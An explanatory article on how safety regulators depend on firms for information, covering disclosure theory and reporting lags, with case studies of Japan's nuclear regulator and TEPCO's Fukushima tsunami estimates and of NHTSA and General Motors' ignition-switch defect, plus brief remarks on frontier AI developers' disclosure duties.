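# Information asymmetry between safety regulators and the firms they oversee

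## What a safety regulator knows, and who tells it

A safety regulator is a public body that decides whether a product or activity is safe enough to continue, and can order a firm to change, recall or stop it. Nuclear power, cars, aircraft and medicines have had such regulators for decades. Since 2025 the European Union, California and New York have placed comparable duties on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Regulators seldom build or run the products they oversee. Most of what they know comes from submissions, which are the test results, risk assessments, incident reports and answers to questions that firms give them as evidence.

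In economics, information asymmetry means that one party to a relationship knows something relevant that the other does not. Here the firm knows more than its regulator. *Seeking Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, 2004) examines the problem from the regulator's side and gives fairly ordinary reasons for it. Manufacturers run their own tests, hear complaints from customers and workers, and understand their own processes. Tobacco companies knew about the dangers of cigarettes, and chemical firms about the health risks of vinyl chloride emissions, decades before government knew or could have known. *Private Information in the Regulation of Risk* (2023), a book chapter by the political scientist Rebecca Perlman, describes how regulators also depend on firms for information in aerospace, consumer products, pharmaceuticals and industrial chemicals. It adds that this dependence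 may let producers influence when rules change as well as what the rules require.

### Hidden facts, hidden conduct, capture and shared ignorance

A firm can know more than its regulator about its product or its own behaviour. A hidden fact is a property of the product, such as a part that fails in cold weather or a side effect that appeared in an overseas trial. Hidden conduct is something the firm does or fails to do, such as skipping an inspection or departing from its written safety procedure. A regulator with a good laboratory can sometimes find a hidden fact by testing the product, but the evidence of hidden conduct is mainly in the firm's records and the memories of its staff.

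Both kinds occur in AI. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that developers disclose the capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance of models they use inside the company, before or without public release. Capabilities are facts about the model, but most of the other items concern the developer's conduct, so a regulator able to test the model would still miss much of the list.

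Regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry's interests instead of the public's, is a different failing from a lack of information. A regulator that fails to act on a problem may be captured, or it may not have been told about the problem. These are hard to tell apart from outside without finding out what the agency had in its files, and when. Each can also contribute to the other. Coglianese and colleagues note the concern that agencies that rely heavily on industry information gradually adopt the industry's view without noticing. But they also argue that some closeness to individual firms may serve the public, if those firms give up information that leads to better rules.

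In other cases the firm does not know either, so a duty to report reveals nothing. For AI, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats gaps in scientific understanding separately from information asymmetries, and says the asymmetries would remain even if scientists closed the gaps. Such gaps can be large. Wagner (2011), in *Using Competition-Based Regulation to Bridge the Toxics Data Gap*, described US regulators who had little information of any kind for judging the hazards of chemicals and could not be sure that the limited existing research was unbiased.

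When neither the firm nor the regulator knows about a hazard, the firm may have chosen not to find out. A firm that expects bad results to bring costly changes has a reason not to run the test. The economics of disclosure, discussed below, makes this point somewhat more precise.

### Where submissions enter

Firms supply evidence to regulators at approval, in incident reports and during investigations, and the evidence has a different weakness at each point.

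When a firm needs approval, the regulator can withhold it until the firm supplies evidence. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires trial data before a company may sell a new drug, and the Federal Aviation Administration requires extensive test results before it certifies an aircraft design. Coglianese and colleagues cite a 2003 estimate by the White House budget office that 39.7% of authorised federal information requests were, like these, conditions for obtaining or keeping some benefit. But the applicant selects the evidence, and the agency usually cannot check it independently. When Eli Lilly applied to market the drug Oraflex, it did not disclose overseas deaths associated with it. By the time the company pleaded guilty and withdrew the drug, Oraflex had reportedly caused about fifty deaths in the United States. Penalties deter firms from withholding evidence, particularly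 firms that will need the same agency's approval again, but only in proportion to the chance of being caught.

After approval, the law may oblige a firm to report certain events or findings. The condition that creates this duty is called the reporting trigger, and usually the firm itself judges whether it has been met. The US Toxic Substances Control Act requires companies to hand over scientific studies they have conducted on toxic substances, with fines of up to $25,000 a day for each violation. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) later offered an amnesty to firms that had failed to do so, companies submitted 11,000 old studies. *Unreasonable Risk*, a critical account of the chemical industry, gives a similar figure of more than 10,000 and dates the submissions to 1991 and 1992. The number is good evidence that non-reporting was widespread, but weaker evidence of how much danger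 went unreported, because an amnesty gives firms a strong reason to submit everything, whether important or trivial.

An investigation starts from the regulator's own suspicion, and its findings depend on what the regulator thinks to ask. US courts have generally upheld broad demands for documents, but a firm under subpoena rarely volunteers anything beyond the literal request, and the regulator can hardly prove that something is missing once the firm has given some answer. Some agencies lack subpoena power. The FDA had no general subpoena power in its tobacco inquiry of the 1990s, so its commissioner, David Kessler, had a laboratory look for added nicotine in cigarettes. The staff repeated the tests hundreds of times and found nothing useful. The better leads came from current and former industry employees and from patent applications. To support those applications, tobacco companies had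 advertised a skill at controlling nicotine levels that they had not disclosed to the FDA.

The employees' accounts were independent evidence, information about a product that reaches the regulator without passing through the firm. Accident records, academic studies and press investigations can serve the same purpose. The amount of such evidence depends on how visible the product is. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that a publicly released AI model generates user reports, outside research, media coverage and scrutiny by competitors, while a model deployed only internally generates none of these. They contrast internal deployment with nuclear plants, where US inspectors work on site with access to monitoring data, and with drugs, where the FDA sees trial protocols before testing begins. They describe a circular problem for internal AI systems,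 in which a regulator needs information to exercise oversight but could compel that information only through oversight.

### What makes a problem urgent

The urgency of a case depends on how likely harm is, how severe it would be, how widely it would spread, and how fast it would grow. A regulator with many open cases ranks them, formally or by instinct, on some mix of these factors, and the firms involved hold much of the information about each factor.

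| Input | What outsiders can often see | What usually only the firm can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Accidents and public complaints | Test failures, warranty claims, and the number of units or hours in use |
| Severity | Deaths and injuries, after the event | What internal tests indicate about the worst case |
| Spread | Total sales or user numbers | Which units contain the faulty part; where a model runs inside the company |
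| Speed | A trend in public reports, with a delay | A trend in internal reports; plans for production or deployment |

Severity is the easiest of these to judge from outside, at least once people have been hurt. Probability is much harder to judge, partly because the regulator needs to know the total number of units. Twelve failures among ten million units may be chance, but twelve among ten thousand would alarm most engineers, and complaints made directly to the regulator don't include that total. The regulator also needs to know the cause. Coglianese and colleagues recall that after the blowouts of Firestone tyres, the US road-safety regulator had to work out how much heat, underinflation, the tyres' design or manufacture, and the vehicles themselves had contributed. Each explanation implies a different estimate of how many more tyres will fail.

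Errors in these inputs multiply, so a regulator that estimates both the probability and the number of exposed people at half their true values will estimate the expected harm at a quarter of its true value. The faster use grows, the more people are exposed while the regulator waits for better evidence. If the number of users doubles every month, a three-month inquiry ends with eight times as many people exposed as when it began. Information that was accurate when collected may then be of little help. The economists David Sappington and Joseph Stiglitz, whom Coglianese and colleagues quote, made this point about firms' technology and costs. Regulators learn about these "only with a lag", and the information may no longer describe the current situation.

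### The four lags

A regulator's response to a danger can be delayed at four stages. Detection lag is the time the firm takes to notice the event or defect. Reporting lag is the time the firm then takes to tell the regulator. Recognition lag is the time the regulator takes to understand the information it has received, and action lag is the time it then takes to act.

The division lets us ask whether fuller information would have brought earlier action. Suppose a defect went unaddressed for five years. If the firm knew for four of them and kept quiet, a prompt report might have prevented most of the delay. If the regulator had the report for four years but nobody connected it with the accidents, stricter reporting duties would have made little difference, though more engineers on the regulator's staff might have helped a lot. If the regulator understood the problem and still waited, its powers,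 budget, legal caution or capture must explain the delay.

It is not always easy to tell where one lag ends and the next begins. During detection lag, neither the firm nor the regulator knows about the problem, unless independent evidence reaches the regulator first. An outsider can distinguish this from reporting lag only by learning when the firm first knew, and the firm holds that information. A late notice, such as OpenAI's to Australia of a breach by its agent, could in principle reflect either lag. In large organisations, it is even harder to establish when the firm knew, because an engineer may notice a fault long before anyone with authority to report it does. Recognition lag also depends partly on the firm, because a complete submission can still make the important page hard to find.

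### Why a firm may stay silent

The obvious reason firms stay silent is that disclosure costs them money, through a recall, a delayed launch, a lawsuit or a stricter rule. Coglianese and colleagues add that the costs and benefits depend on what other firms do. They treat information gathering as a strategic game and illustrate it with two firms, A and B, that both hold information the regulator wants and can each reveal it or stay silent. The numbers below are their illustrative payoffs, with A's first.

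| Outcome | Firms with equal interests | B gains from revealing |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay silent | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| Only A reveals | 8, 0 | 8, 0 |
| Only B reveals | 0, 8 | 0, 11 |
| Both reveal | 6, 6 | 4, 6 |

When the firms have equal interests, each does best if both stay silent, and neither gains by being the only one to reveal information. But each will stay silent only as long as it trusts the other to do the same, because a firm that stays silent while its rival reveals gets nothing. In the right-hand column, B does better by revealing, both when A stays silent (11 against 10) and when A reveals (6 against 0). A can foresee this, so it reveals too and gets 4 instead of 0. Even the suspicion that a rival has B's payoffs may be enough to make a firm reveal first.

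S.C. Johnson Wax was a real firm like B. In the 1970s, aerosol makers tried to stay united against a ban on chlorofluorocarbon propellants, gases that damage the ozone layer. S.C. Johnson Wax used them in only a small fraction of its aerosols and had developed a water-based alternative twenty years earlier. It announced that it would stop using them, which showed officials that a ban was feasible. Coglianese and colleagues therefore advise regulators to look first for the firm or employee with the least to lose, and to use penalties and rewards when no such source exists. Firms that cooperate can face retaliation from their industry. A former vice president of a large retail company told Coglianese and colleagues in an interview that after his firm cooperated with regulators, competitors sometimes tried to delay its new construction projects.

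The paper acknowledges that its model is simplified, since a firm can only disclose everything truthfully or disclose nothing. The model also fits some safety problems better than others. The hazards of a propellant are known across an industry, so a regulator can play firms off against each other. But a defect in one company's part may be known only to that company, and then its employees and suppliers are the people who might reveal it.

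Firms sometimes volunteer bad news about their own products. In 2002 the chemical company Syngenta sued the EPA for failing to ban a pesticide for which it had once held the patent and been the only seller. *For Safety or Profit?* (Perlman, 2019) explains that once a patent expires, generic producers can sell the old product cheaply, and a ban clears the market for the original company's newer, patented and more expensive replacement. Risk data that would have hurt the company while the patent lasted can then help it. A firm that controls such data can therefore choose when to alarm the regulator.

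To test the theory, Perlman examined changes between 1996 and 2015 in US tolerances, the maximum pesticide residues that the law allows on food. Companies' financial interests explained a significant part of the changes even after she accounted for the products' main safety characteristics, according to Princeton University's *Pesticide Companies Leverage Regulations for Financial Gains* (2019). That adjustment matters because older pesticides may simply be more dangerous. In *How Precaution Begets Bias*, Perlman (2023) traces the pattern to rules that required a precautionary re-evaluation of products already on the market. Innovative companies had campaigned for those rules, and generic producers had opposed them. She attributes the companies' success to their information advantage under such rules rather than to political power, so her case counts as asymmetry without capture.

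The motive she identifies applies only to a firm with a profitable replacement to sell. A company whose only product is under suspicion has no comparable reason to disclose its risks. Her statistical evidence comes from agrochemicals, where replacements are common. But in other industries, too, the timing of a disclosure can be a commercial decision, so a sudden flow of risk data does not necessarily mean that the risk has grown.

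### What a regulator can infer from silence

If one argument from economics held everywhere, most of this information asymmetry would be harmless. Suppose products have a safety grade from 1 to 5, and each firm knows its own grade and can prove it at no cost. A firm with a 5 will publish its grade. Everyone can then infer that a silent firm has at most a 4, so a firm with a 4 gains by publishing too, and then so does a firm with a 3. This process, known as unravelling, continues until only the worst firm has nothing to gain by publishing, and its silence reveals its grade.

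The unravelling argument requires that everyone knows the firm has the information. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information from shareholders even when releasing it would not affect the firm's future earnings. Later theorists took from his work the case of a sender who may have no evidence. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) states the general result that unravelling fails when the amount of evidence is uncertain and the sender cannot prove that it has none. A firm with bad test results can then pass for one that never found anything. Disclosure costs have a similar effect, and *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), in its summary of the theory, lists both among the standard reasons disclosure stays incomplete.

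Safety regulators are normally in the position Dye describes, and a small calculation gives a sense of how much this matters. Suppose 100 of 1,000 products have a serious defect, and each maker of a defective product has a 60% chance of knowing about it. On average, the makers will know about 60 of the defects and be unaware of the other 40. Firms with sound products have nothing to report, and the regulator has no other evidence.

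If every firm that knows of a defect reports it, the regulator receives 60 reports. Of the 940 firms that remain silent, 40 have a defective product, so silence lowers the probability of a defect from 10% to about 4.3%. If knowing firms report only one time in five, the regulator receives 12 reports, and 88 of the 988 silent firms have a defective product. Silence then lowers the probability only to about 8.9%. In general, where *d* is the prior probability of a defect, *k* the probability that a firm with a defect knows of it, and *r* the probability that a knowing firm reports, the probability of a defect given silence is

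*d*(1 − *kr*) / (1 − *dkr*).

Suppose the regulator investigates whenever the probability of a defect exceeds 5%. Given the same evidence, it will wait if it believes that firms report every defect they know about, but investigate every silent firm if it believes that they report only one in five. In this example, it should wait only if it thinks that at least 88% of firms that know of a defect report it. If it assumes full reporting when the true rate is one in five, it will fail to investigate 88 defective products, 48 of them made by firms that know about the defect.

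Experimental evidence gives some reason to expect regulators to err by trusting firms too much. In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015), one player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and either disclosed it truthfully or said nothing. A second player then guessed the number and earned more for accuracy, while the first earned more when the guess was high. In theory, only a 1 should stay hidden. Players almost always disclosed the highest numbers but withheld some of the middling ones, and they earned more by doing so because the guessers overestimated undisclosed numbers. The guessers improved when they learned the true number immediately after every round, but much more slowly when feedback was delayed or aggregated.

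The subjects were not regulators, who have professional training and can ask questions. But regulators get worse feedback than anyone in the laboratory, because they may learn what a silent firm knew only years later, or never. The legal setting can also encourage trust. *No news is good news*, a model of disclosure by firms that face lawsuits, shows that a market that expects firms to reveal bad news rewards those that disclose nothing, and that any firm can imitate silence, which is not true of proof of a good result.

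A duty to report, if the regulator can enforce it, raises *r* but may also lower *k*. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) models firms that can choose how much to learn about their products. In the model, firms learn more when disclosure is voluntary, because they can keep unfavourable results to themselves. Mandatory disclosure is better for any given amount of information, but it can reduce that amount. In the example above, suppose that a strict duty makes every knowing firm report but also discourages testing, so that only 30% of firms with a defect know of it. The regulator now receives 30 reports instead of 12. Yet 70 of the 970 silent firms, or about 7.2%, still have a defective product. None of the silent firms is hiding anything, but a regulator with a 5% threshold would have to investigate them all.

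## Japan's nuclear regulator and the Fukushima tsunami estimates

By 2008, engineers at the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, nearly three times the height the company had planned for. TEPCO's managers did not believe the result and sent the method out for further study. The disclosure models above do not cover this case, because they assume that a firm either knows of a defect or does not. The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), received the 15.7-metre figure on 7 March 2011. Four days later a tsunami more than 15 metres high struck the plant and knocked out almost all its power and reactor cooling. Three reactors melted down, and more than 110,000 people evacuated.

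The most detailed account of who knew what is *事故の未然防止、被害の拡大防止に関連して検討する必要がある事項*, a chapter on accident prevention in the interim report of the government's Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations. The dates and heights below come from it unless another source is named. Heights are above the local reference sea level.

### An industry method and an official warning

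TEPCO obtained its licences for the plant between 1966 and 1972 on the assumption of a 3.1-metre tsunami, the highest level observed at a nearby port in 1960. Japan had no standard way of estimating tsunamis at nuclear plants until February 2002, when a subcommittee of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published one. The power companies had started this work as their own research, without a request from the regulator. Academics sat on the subcommittee, but staff from TEPCO and the industry's research institute helped prepare its papers.

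The method starts from past tsunamis whose heights are reliably known. Engineers fit a model of the earthquake fault to each one, vary the model's assumptions within reason, and take the worst result for the site. The first step excludes any tsunami too old to have left good records, a limit that the published document did not mention. The subcommittee discussed adding a safety margin but chose a multiplier of 1.0, which adds none, because the calculated heights already averaged about twice the historical ones.

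The method gave a tsunami height of 5.4 to 5.7 metres for Fukushima Daiichi. TEPCO raised some equipment at one reactor and reported the result to NISA, which gave no particular instructions. NISA knew the method had limits, because TEPCO and others had told its staff in January 2002 that a larger tsunami could not be ruled out scientifically.

That July, the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion warned of a larger threat. Its researchers concluded that a major tsunami-generating earthquake could occur anywhere along the ocean trench off north-eastern Japan, including the stretch off Fukushima, where none was on record. TEPCO later gave the magnitude in that opinion as about 8.2. The opinion was public, so NISA could learn of it without TEPCO. But official advice was divided. In 2006 the government's Central Disaster Management Council left earthquakes off Fukushima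 out of its disaster planning because nobody had confirmed that they recurred.

### The re-check of 2006

On 19 September 2006 the Nuclear Safety Commission, a separate body that reviewed NISA's work, revised its guide to earthquake-resistant design. The new guide required each plant to withstand any tsunami that designers could reasonably expect, even "extremely rarely", during the plant's life. The next day NISA ordered operators to check their existing plants against it.

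Each operator had to submit a plan for the work and then a report on whether its plant met the new standard. For tsunamis, the operator had to simulate the highest and lowest water levels and show in the report that neither would endanger the plant. NISA told operators to use the latest knowledge, but the steps it prescribed closely followed the engineers' 2002 method. Its staff had not systematically reviewed the tsunami research published since then. No one had settled what "extremely rarely" meant, either. Several people involved in the guide had in mind a period of more than 100,000 years, while the method relied on records covering a few hundred.

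The order had no firm deadline because NISA left operators to draw up their own plans, and the guide was a set of review criteria rather than a legal requirement. In July 2007, an earthquake shook TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant far harder than its designers had assumed, and work on ground shaking then took priority across the industry. In March 2008, TEPCO filed an interim report on one reactor at Fukushima Daiichi. According to a TEPCO timeline (2011), the interim report left tsunamis for the final report. Japan's parliamentary commission of inquiry, NAIIC, found that TEPCO had originally promised the final report for June 2009 but had internally postponed it to January 2016.

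TEPCO would have had to state and defend a tsunami height in the final report. Because the company set the pace of the re-check, it could decide when that height would be formally reviewed. NISA staff sometimes urged TEPCO to hurry with the report but never made a written demand for it.

### From the estimate to the disclosure

TEPCO's engineers had to decide how to treat the 2002 warning before they could complete the re-check. In February 2008 an outside expert advised them to take it into account. They took the fault model of an 1896 earthquake further north, placed it off Fukushima, and by early June had calculated tsunami heights of 9.3 to 10.2 metres near two of the reactors and 15.7 metres at the southern edge of the site.

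Sakae Muto, deputy head of the nuclear division, heard the results on about 10 June and asked for more work on possible defences. At a second meeting, on about 31 July, staff told him that a seawall would cost tens of billions of yen and take about four years. Muto decided to have the engineers' society study the warning and to continue the re-check under the 2002 method in the meantime. He also decided that TEPCO would build defences if the study showed they were needed. TEPCO expected an answer in October 2012.

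A second estimate, based on the Jogan tsunami of 869, reached NISA much sooner. Researchers were reconstructing that tsunami from sand deposits. In autumn 2008 the seismologist Kenji Satake gave TEPCO a draft paper on it, from which the company calculated a height of 8.6 to 9.2 metres. In mid-2009 a member of NISA's own expert panel said that the re-check should consider the Jogan tsunami, and a NISA examiner asked TEPCO for an explanation. Masao Yoshida, who managed the company's nuclear facilities, told his staff not to give the calculated height unless NISA explicitly asked for it. At the first meeting, on 28 August, they presented only the 5-to-6-metre result of the old method. The examiner then asked for the Jogan figure and received it on 7 September. TEPCO's staff did not mention the 15.7-metre estimate, which the examiner did not know about.

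| Date | Event | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| July 2002 | Government researchers publish their warning | Detection lag can be counted from here |
| Early June 2008 | TEPCO calculates 15.7 metres | Detection lag ends after almost six years; reporting lag begins |
| 7 September 2009 | NISA receives the Jogan estimate | Reporting lag on Jogan ends after less than a year; the examiner grasps the danger, and action lag begins |
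| March 2010 | A senior NISA official hears that a tsunami could exceed ground level | Recognition lag continues at senior level |
| 7 March 2011 | NISA receives the 15.7-metre figure | Reporting lag ends after 33 months |
| 11 March 2011 | The tsunami strikes | Action lag stands at four days for the higher figure and 18 months for Jogan |

The examiner understood in September 2009 that a tsunami above 8 metres would flood the seawater pumps and stop the reactors' cooling. He and his section chief nevertheless saw no urgency. They did not order any work or tell their superiors, and TEPCO took their reaction as consent. In March 2010 a senior official, Yoshinori Moriyama, asked about Fukushima, and a subordinate told him that even a simple calculation put the tsunami above the level of the site, so TEPCO would probably need a seawall. Moriyama did not ask how high the tsunami would be, and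 he later told the inquiry that he had not been sensitive enough to the information.

NISA moved faster in February 2011, when it learned that the earthquake researchers would soon publish a revised opinion covering the Jogan tsunami. The hazard was no greater than it had been in 2009, but NISA's staff now expected people to ask them whether Fukushima was safe, so they contacted TEPCO the same day. At the meeting on 7 March, an examiner warned that a final report filed after the method had changed would look unacceptable to the public.

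### Capture, and what the courts decided

NAIIC concluded that NISA's lack of expertise had led to regulatory capture and to the postponement of new rules. The commission's chairman called the accident a man-made disaster that "could and should have been foreseen and prevented", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Fukushima Tsunami Nuclear Disaster Man-Made, Investigation Finds*. The commission also found that since 2006 both NISA and TEPCO had known that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. That year TEPCO described the effects of such flooding to a study group that included NISA. The group assumed a tsunami height and did not estimate how likely it was, so NISA then understood how severe the flooding would be but not how probable it was.

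NISA also had reason to doubt that TEPCO would volunteer bad news. In August 2002, the agency had disclosed that TEPCO had falsified records of its own inspections over many years. The lead had come two years earlier from a former inspector for a contractor, so the evidence did not depend on TEPCO's own reporting. Under the earlier calculation, NISA should have assumed a low reporting rate for TEPCO and treated the company's silence as weak evidence that nothing was wrong.

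The government inquiry's *Executive Summary of the Interim Report* (2011) gives a less sinister explanation: the limits of voluntary safety measures, regulators' weak organisational capacity, and poor communication between specialists. Some of its evidence supports NAIIC on expertise. The Nuclear Safety Commission had only four or five staff working on the new guide, and the group that revised it had no tsunami specialist. But a lack of expertise does not explain why NISA's examiner did not act in September 2009, when he had the figures and understood what they meant for the pumps. His inaction is equally consistent with capture and with an overstretched agency preoccupied with ground shaking, and the inquiry's account does not show that he was protecting TEPCO.

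The courts have been more sympathetic to the regulator than either inquiry was. In June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that the state was not liable, before the settlement described in The Japan Times' *Evacuees from Fukushima nuclear meltdown reach settlement with Tepco* (2026). The majority reasoned that NISA could at most have made TEPCO build a seawall designed for the tsunami estimated in 2008, and that the real tsunami, caused by a much larger earthquake, would probably have overwhelmed it. One of the four justices dissented, arguing that watertight buildings could have saved the plant. Lower courts have followed the majority. The Osaka District Court did so in September 2026, as 张 (2026) reported for Xinhua in *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者*.

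Judges have disagreed on whether TEPCO's managers could have foreseen the tsunami. A court in 2022 ordered four former executives to pay the company ¥13 trillion for failing to prevent the disaster. *The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11* (2026) reports that the Tokyo High Court overturned that ruling in June 2025, finding that the executives could not reasonably have predicted so large a tsunami. Evacuees still win damages from TEPCO, most recently ¥63 million for 212 residents in October 2026, according to Edaily's *日법원 "도쿄전력, 후쿠시마원전 피해자 212명에 5억 배상* (2026). Those awards do not settle whether the tsunami was foreseeable, because Japanese law makes a nuclear operator liable for such damage without proof of negligence.

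The rulings are also compatible with the view that earlier action would have helped. A four-year seawall project begun in July 2008 would not have been finished by March 2011. However, the Investigation Committee thought that TEPCO should also have prepared for a severe accident, and criticised it for having no plan or equipment for a total loss of power. Such preparations could have been ready much sooner than a seawall. A modest response helped at the Tokai Daini plant, further down the coast. After Ibaraki prefecture published new flood maps in 2007, the plant's operator decided to raise a protective wall from 4.9 to 6.1 metres. The 2011 tsunami reached about 5.4 metres there. Water got in through unfinished openings and stopped one emergency generator, but the other two kept the reactor cool.

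NISA's response to the Jogan estimate suggests that it would not have ordered anything of the kind if TEPCO had reported the 15.7-metre estimate in June 2008. The higher figure was more alarming because it implied that buildings would flood as well as pumps, but Moriyama heard much the same in March 2010 and did not act on it. A public report might have had more effect, because NISA acted quickly once it expected questions.

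### When is an estimate firm enough to report?

TEPCO's managers gave several reasons for waiting. The 2002 warning did not specify where an earthquake would strike or how large it would be. Their engineers had simply moved a fault model from another part of the coast to the worst possible place, so Muto and Yoshida regarded the result as hypothetical and thought no such tsunami would come. They also considered the Jogan estimate unreliable, because Satake's paper called for more surveys of sand deposits to settle the fault model. They were busy trying to restart Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, and they feared an offshore seawall would push water towards neighbouring villages.

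These are fair reasons to hesitate over a seawall, but weaker ones for not telling the regulator. A wall costs tens of billions of yen and a briefing costs almost nothing, so a much smaller chance that the estimates are right should be enough to justify the briefing. The main risk to the firm in telling NISA was that the agency might order the wall or close the plant, but a regulator needs the information so that it can make those decisions.

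In December 2010 the engineers' subcommittee leaned towards a different fault model for the waters off Fukushima. TEPCO's calculation with that model still gave a tsunami height of up to 13.6 metres, well above the ground on which the four worst-hit reactors stood. The company presented this figure to NISA only at the meeting in March 2011, after NISA had asked for an update. Four days before that meeting, TEPCO had asked the earthquake researchers to soften their wording on the Jogan tsunami.

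A firm that reports only once it is confident, as OpenAI did in a case discussed below, decides how much evidence is enough and how quickly to gather it. Requiring firms to report every trial calculation would overwhelm a small agency with worst-case estimates and might discourage engineers from producing them. A more workable rule would base reporting on what a finding would mean if it were true. TEPCO's estimate, if correct, invalidated the tsunami height on which the plant's safety assessment rested, and that was clear as soon as the engineers had the number. Management's behaviour could also trigger reporting. By 10 June 2008, a senior executive had taken the estimate seriously enough to ask what permits a seawall would need.

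Either trigger would have brought the figure and its uncertainties to NISA in the summer of 2008. An expert whom TEPCO consulted that December gave the company similar advice. He said TEPCO could act on the official warning or ignore it, but would need positive evidence that no such tsunami had occurred to ignore it.

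## The US road-safety regulator and General Motors' ignition switches

In June 2007 General Motors (GM) sent the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) a police report on a fatal crash. A Wisconsin state trooper had concluded that the airbags didn't work because the car's ignition switch had slipped. NHTSA had the report for more than six years before GM recalled the cars in February 2014, whereas Japan's nuclear regulator had TEPCO's highest tsunami estimate for four days before the tsunami.

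The switch was in small cars such as the Chevrolet Cobalt and Saturn Ion. The key turned so easily that a knock from the driver's knee, or sometimes a bump in the road, could move it from "run" to "accessory" or "off". This cut the engine, removed power assistance from the steering and brakes, and disabled the airbags. A driver who then lost control could crash without a working airbag.

### From the first complaints to the recall

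According to the Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report*, GM chose the switch in 2001 over a version with a longer plunger, the part that holds the key in position. The Center is a consumer group that has long campaigned against both GM and NHTSA. Owners began complaining to NHTSA in 2003. *Cover-Up of Vehicle Defects* (Cho, DeMiguel and Hwang, 2020) reports that the US government later found GM had known of the fault as early as 2004. In June 2005 a Cobalt owner sent NHTSA a copy of her letter to GM, which called the problem "a safety/recall issue if there ever was one" and described how a dealer's service manager had switched off her car with his knee.

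In 2006 GM started fitting the longer plunger but did not give the redesigned switch a new part number. Anyone comparing an older car with a newer one by part number would have concluded both had the same switch. The Center calls the change a "silent remedy" because GM improved the cars it was still making and left the older ones on the road.

GM's board later hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long. He wrote that the switch problem "passed through an astonishing number of committees" but that he could not identify any decision-maker, according to NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014). His *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014) describes one committee that included engineers from different vehicle systems so that they would recognise when a fault in one system affected another. It also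 describes a product safety team that tried to reproduce drivers' complaints by driving around a company car park, according to Insurance Journal (2014).

US law requires a carmaker to notify NHTSA within five working days of determining that a vehicle has a safety defect. The deadline depends on the firm's own decision, so if nobody there makes that decision, the firm can go for years without triggering it.

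GM announced the recall on 7 February 2014 and had extended it twice by the end of March, to about 2.6 million cars. Cho and colleagues cite a repair cost of 57 cents per car. GM at first counted 13 deaths, but by June 2015 its compensation fund had accepted 114 death claims and 229 injury claims. The totals reached 124 and 275 that August.

### What carmakers submit, and how NHTSA screens it

Congress created an early-warning system for car defects in the TREAD Act of 2000, after the Firestone tyre failures. *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), an audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, is the fullest account of how the system worked. The Secretary of Transportation requested the audit after GM's ignition-switch recall. The facts below about NHTSA's procedures and files come from it unless another source is named.

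Every quarter, each manufacturer sends NHTSA counts of warranty claims, consumer complaints, property damage claims and reports from dealers. NHTSA cannot trace a count to a particular car or incident without asking the manufacturer for more information. Manufacturers also send documents on individual cases, including every claim or notice of a death or injury, and "field reports" of failures from sources other than dealers, such as company employees.

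The manufacturer gives each report one of 24 codes for vehicle systems and conditions, such as steering, airbags or fire, although a typical car has over 15,000 components. NHTSA's analysts told the auditors that when manufacturers asked which code to use, they let the manufacturers decide. Some manufacturers wrote "strange odor" in their reports to avoid the fire category. NHTSA could inspect manufacturers' records to check their submissions but had never done so, and the director of its defects office said that the agency relied on the "honor system". One manufacturer left out about 1,700 death and injury claims. NHTSA staff had asked it about inconsistencies in 2011 or 2012, but the agency took no action until the firm confessed in October 2014.

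NHTSA ran statistical tests on the data to pick out unusual vehicles. It had not worked out what scores to expect if no car had a defect, so it could not tell a real signal from chance variation. The staff who interpreted the scores had no training in statistics.

NHTSA relied more on complaints that owners sent to it directly. These are independent evidence, but one employee first screened all of them. In 2014 he reviewed about 330 a day, spent seconds on each and forwarded about a tenth.

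### One fault under several headings

The documents about the ignition switch ended up in different categories.

| Document | What it described | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's complaint, September 2003 | A Saturn Ion's engine cut out three times when the driver's knee hit the keys | "Unknown or Other" and headlight switch |
| GM employee's report, March 2005 | A Cobalt stalled on a highway when a knee hit the key holder | Engine and engine cooling |
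| GM bulletin to dealers, October 2006 | The key could turn by accident and cut electrical systems | Steering |
| GM employee's report, May 2007 | A Pontiac Solstice switched off several times when a knee hit the key ring | Electrical |
| Death report on the Wisconsin crash of October 2006 | The switch was in "accessory" and the airbags did not deploy | None of the listed systems |

NHTSA's contractors misfiled the first of these reports, and GM categorised the rest. A count by category would have shown only one of them under each of several headings. Not all of the choices look evasive, since none of the 24 codes covers the ignition, and "engine" and "electrical" were both defensible for a switch that stopped the engine. The code for the fatal crash is harder to excuse, because the trooper's report in GM's own file named both the switch and the airbags. But that code is in dispute, since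 a chronology by the Center for Auto Safety lists the Wisconsin death among those that GM had reported under airbags.

The danger was still partly visible despite the categories. In March 2007 an NHTSA analyst used the early-warning data to flag a trend of airbags failing to deploy in Cobalts. In 2011 NHTSA compared 22 models with possible airbag problems, and the Cobalt ranked second for injuries and fourth for deaths in manufacturers' reports, but only fifteenth in owners' complaints. The firm's submissions were therefore more alarming than the independent evidence on which NHTSA's screeners mainly relied. However, the categories obscured the cause, which linked stalling engines to airbags that did not deploy.

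### The decisions of 2007 and 2010

In September 2007 an NHTSA screener proposed an investigation of airbags in Cobalts and Ions, citing 29 crashes, 11 injuries and 4 deaths. A panel of managers and staff rejected the proposal in November and did not record why. Staff later told the auditors that the panel had blamed unbelted drivers and cars leaving the road. An airbag specialist had also argued that complaints about these cars were no more frequent than about similar models.

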